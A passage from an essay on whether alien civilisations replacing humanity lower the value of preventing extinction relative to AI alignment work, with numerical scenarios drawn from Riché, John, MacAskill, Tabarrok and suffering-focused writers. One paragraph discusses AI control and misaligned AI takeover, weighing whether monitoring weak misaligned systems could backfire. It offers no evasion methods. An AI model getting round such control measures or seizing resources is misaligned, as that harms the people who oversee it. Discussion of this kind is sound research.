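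In practice, the aims overlap. When someone asked what people would do differently, another participant found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples, because a more cautious transition to advanced AI serves most of the aims. Someone who stopped prioritizing extinction prevention would find work on asteroids and supervolcanoes less attractive, and work on the welfare and rights of digital minds more attractive. The second change seems particularly important for someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering, because most of the suffering in colonized space would probably be digital.

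### Riché's proposal

Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* proposes a more specific change. It says that people working on AI safety currently try to raise the chance that Earth's civilization both reaches space and is aligned. If other civilizations would colonize most of the space ours didn't, these people should instead try to raise the chance that ours is aligned *given* that it reaches space.

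Riché multiplies the 84% share by 90%, a cautious guess at how good other civilizations are compared with ours per unit of resources. The result is that about 75% of our future's value would survive without us, so preventing extinction loses about three quarters of its value.

In Riché's optimistic scenario, Earth's AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Because only half of misaligned AIs expand in this model, Earth has a 75% chance of expanding, and two thirds of the expansions are aligned. Suppose an aligned future is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. An expansion from Earth is then worth 0.67 on average, and leaving the galaxies to others is worth 75% of that, or 0.5. Preventing extinction is therefore worth 0.17 instead of 0.67.

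Riché also assumes that a given effort changes the odds of an outcome by a fixed factor, so probabilities near 50% are easier to change than probabilities near 0 or 100%. The table gives the results for the optimistic scenario, scaled so that the best option is 100%.

| Kind of work | If nobody would replace us | If others would recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics | 56% | 14% |
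| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 56% |
| Raising the chance of alignment, given expansion | 100% | 100% |
| Dividing effort equally between survival and alignment | 78% | 57% |

In a pessimistic scenario where alignment has only a 1% chance of succeeding, raising that chance is still the best option. The figure for keeping a misaligned AI from expanding falls to 19%, because aliens in this model are about as bad at alignment as we are.

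Such a change could affect a lot of spending. Riché estimates that in 2024 the funder Open Philanthropy gave 4% of its grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, a little over a fifth of what it gave to work on AI risk. But the proposal would change little for AI safety researchers if they already spend most of their effort on alignment rather than survival. Riché doubts that they do, since many seem strongly motivated by preventing extinction.

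Some safety work might do harm. *AI control* means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that they can't cause a catastrophe even if they are misaligned. It works best on early, relatively weak systems, but a weak AI that killed everyone might be unable to survive afterwards, leaving the galaxies to aliens. If control prevents this but society then has an 80% chance of losing to a stronger AI that expands, survival is worth 0.2. If aliens would take 64% of the space and align their AI half the time, their expansion would be worth 0.32, so control would have made things worse.

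Riché thinks this outcome is unlikely, and I agree, because the example holds the later risk fixed. Catching a misaligned AI would warn people about the danger, and controlled systems could help with alignment research. In the example, control does good if it reduces the later risk to below 68%.

Judged by suffering alone, the proposal holds only in part. Raising the chance of alignment reduces suffering if *u* is greater than *h*. Keeping an unaligned AI from expanding prevents 1.36 units of suffering if *u* is 2, but adds 0.34 units if *u* is 0.3.

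### Whether only our own future can be steered

Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, challenged Riché in Tremlett's symposium. John found it implausible that other civilizations would do about as well as ours, because he has some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. Citing his essay *Power Laws of Value*, he added that the best futures are far better than middling ones, so this control could matter a great deal. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about the average value each kind of civilization would produce, not how much difference one person can make.

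John's point is a good reason to work on improving the future, but replacement never weakened the case for that work. His point is not enough to restore the case for preventing extinction. Alien civilizations presumably also have people who try to steer their futures, and any estimate of how well aliens will do should already include what those people achieve. Control over our own future makes Earth better than its replacements only if we use it better than they use theirs, or if we want something they don't.

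If value is as concentrated as John thinks, however, a small advantage would be enough. Suppose the best futures are worth 1,000 and all others 1, and Earth has a 2% chance of one of the best while a typical alien civilization has a 1% chance. Earth's expansion is then worth about 21 and an alien one about 11. At a share of 64%, preventing extinction keeps two thirds of the value it would have without aliens, instead of the 36% it would keep if both expansions were equally valuable. So Riché's estimate that other civilizations are 95–99% as good as ours holds only if value is less concentrated or we have almost no idea whether our chances are better than theirs.

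MacAskill raised a related difficulty. If work today could make our future much better or much worse, it is unclear which of these versions we should expect the aliens' futures to resemble. He suggested asking how our prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilization, and thought we could reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse. Riché conceded that the problem becomes serious for people with a large and predictable influence, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

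This difficulty applies to Riché's own proposal, which favours alignment work because it values an aligned civilization at 1 and a misaligned one at 0. If that is right, civilizations with different chances of alignment differ a lot in value, and work that raises our chance makes us less like the average. If we know nothing about how our chance compares with other civilizations', we can still expect similar results from our civilization and the average one, but that expectation becomes harder to defend the more the work succeeds.

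For suffering, the relevant concentration is among the worst futures. John said he gives low priority to risks of astronomical suffering because he expects our descendants to devote few resources to suffering. He was less confident about the extremes, since maximizing suffering sounds awful to him and maximizing pleasure only "meh". If Earth's expansion had a 1% chance of causing 100 units of suffering per unit of resources, halving that chance would prevent an expected 0.5 units, more than three times the benefit of preventing extinction when survivors keep control.

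### Whether aliens make risky progress more acceptable

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok draws a different lesson from replacement. He argues that if we found intelligent aliens nearby, people who care equally about all beings and all times should worry less about human extinction and accept more risk for the sake of progress. He thinks Hanson's model supports much the same conclusion even if we never find any.

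The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the whole future. Tabarrok replies that if aliens would create that future anyway, the two wars have similar long-run results, and the deaths of the first 99% matter more than the deaths of the last 1%.

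This goes too far unless aliens would settle almost all the galaxies that humans would have settled. If they would settle 64% of them, human extinction still leaves 36% empty. Even if aliens took all but one of the 100,000 galaxies in Laniakea, the remaining one could hold vastly more people than have ever lived on Earth.

Tabarrok's conclusion about risk is stronger. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. This makes sense if disaster is far worse than anything else that could happen. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the future 20% better. Without aliens, the expected value of using it is 0.96, compared with 1 for not using it. If aliens as good as us would take 64% of the space after our extinction, the expected value of using it rises to about 1.09,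 and a classical utilitarian should accept the gamble.

Tabarrok counts AI and biotechnology among the technologies that become more attractive in this way. This is plausible for biotechnology, since a pandemic would leave the galaxies to aliens. The argument doesn't work for an AI that would take the galaxies itself. If the 20% risk is of a takeover that creates nothing of value, the gamble is still worth only 0.96. An AI like this would also endanger the aliens on whose existence the argument depends.

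For someone who counts only suffering, a risk of extinction is less acceptable if aliens would colonize space in our place. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction and doesn't otherwise change the future, in which Earth's colonists would keep control and cause 0.5 units of suffering. On the empty-space baseline, the technology lowers expected suffering to 0.4 units. If aliens would replace us and cause 0.64 units, the technology raises expected suffering to about 0.53 units.

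### Why suffering-focused authors oppose raising the risk of extinction

Several entries in the tables are negative for preventing extinction. The suffering-focused authors who doubt that humanity's survival will reduce suffering still oppose trying to make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni's 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz argues that people may reasonably give priority to something other than preventing extinction, but it also gives strong reasons against doing anything to raise the risk.

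One reason is cooperation. Most people want humanity to survive, and working against them would betray their trust and discredit efforts to reduce suffering, probably for a very long time. Tomasik recommends a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue space colonization in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. Both sides could benefit, because safeguards are compatible with most of what supporters of colonization hope for and reduce suffering whatever the value of *s*.

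Moral uncertainty is another reason. Someone who finds a suffering-focused view convincing could be mistaken, and on most other views causing extinction would be among the worst things anyone could do. DiGiovanni adds that common sense strongly condemns it. The replacement argument also gives a reason for caution. Causing extinction would certainly kill billions of people, while its estimated effect on suffering is small and could change sign. The −0.11 in the table becomes positive if *s* is above 0.75.

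The harm from catastrophes that don't cause extinction may be the most important practical reason. Nuclear wars and pandemics would probably leave survivors, and could raise *q* or *h*. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.6. If *u* is 1, the possibility of extinction lowers expected suffering by 0.011 units, but the possibility of survival with a higher *q* raises it by 0.045. Expected suffering also rises overall if *u* is 0.3 or 2. These figures exclude the disaster's effects on people alive today.

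DiGiovanni acknowledges that a lesser catastrophe might also make it slightly less likely that anyone from Earth ever reaches space, which could reduce suffering. He still thinks it is promising, from a suffering-focused perspective, to prevent the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation. Much of the work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics would therefore be worth supporting even for someone who doubts that preventing extinction itself reduces suffering.
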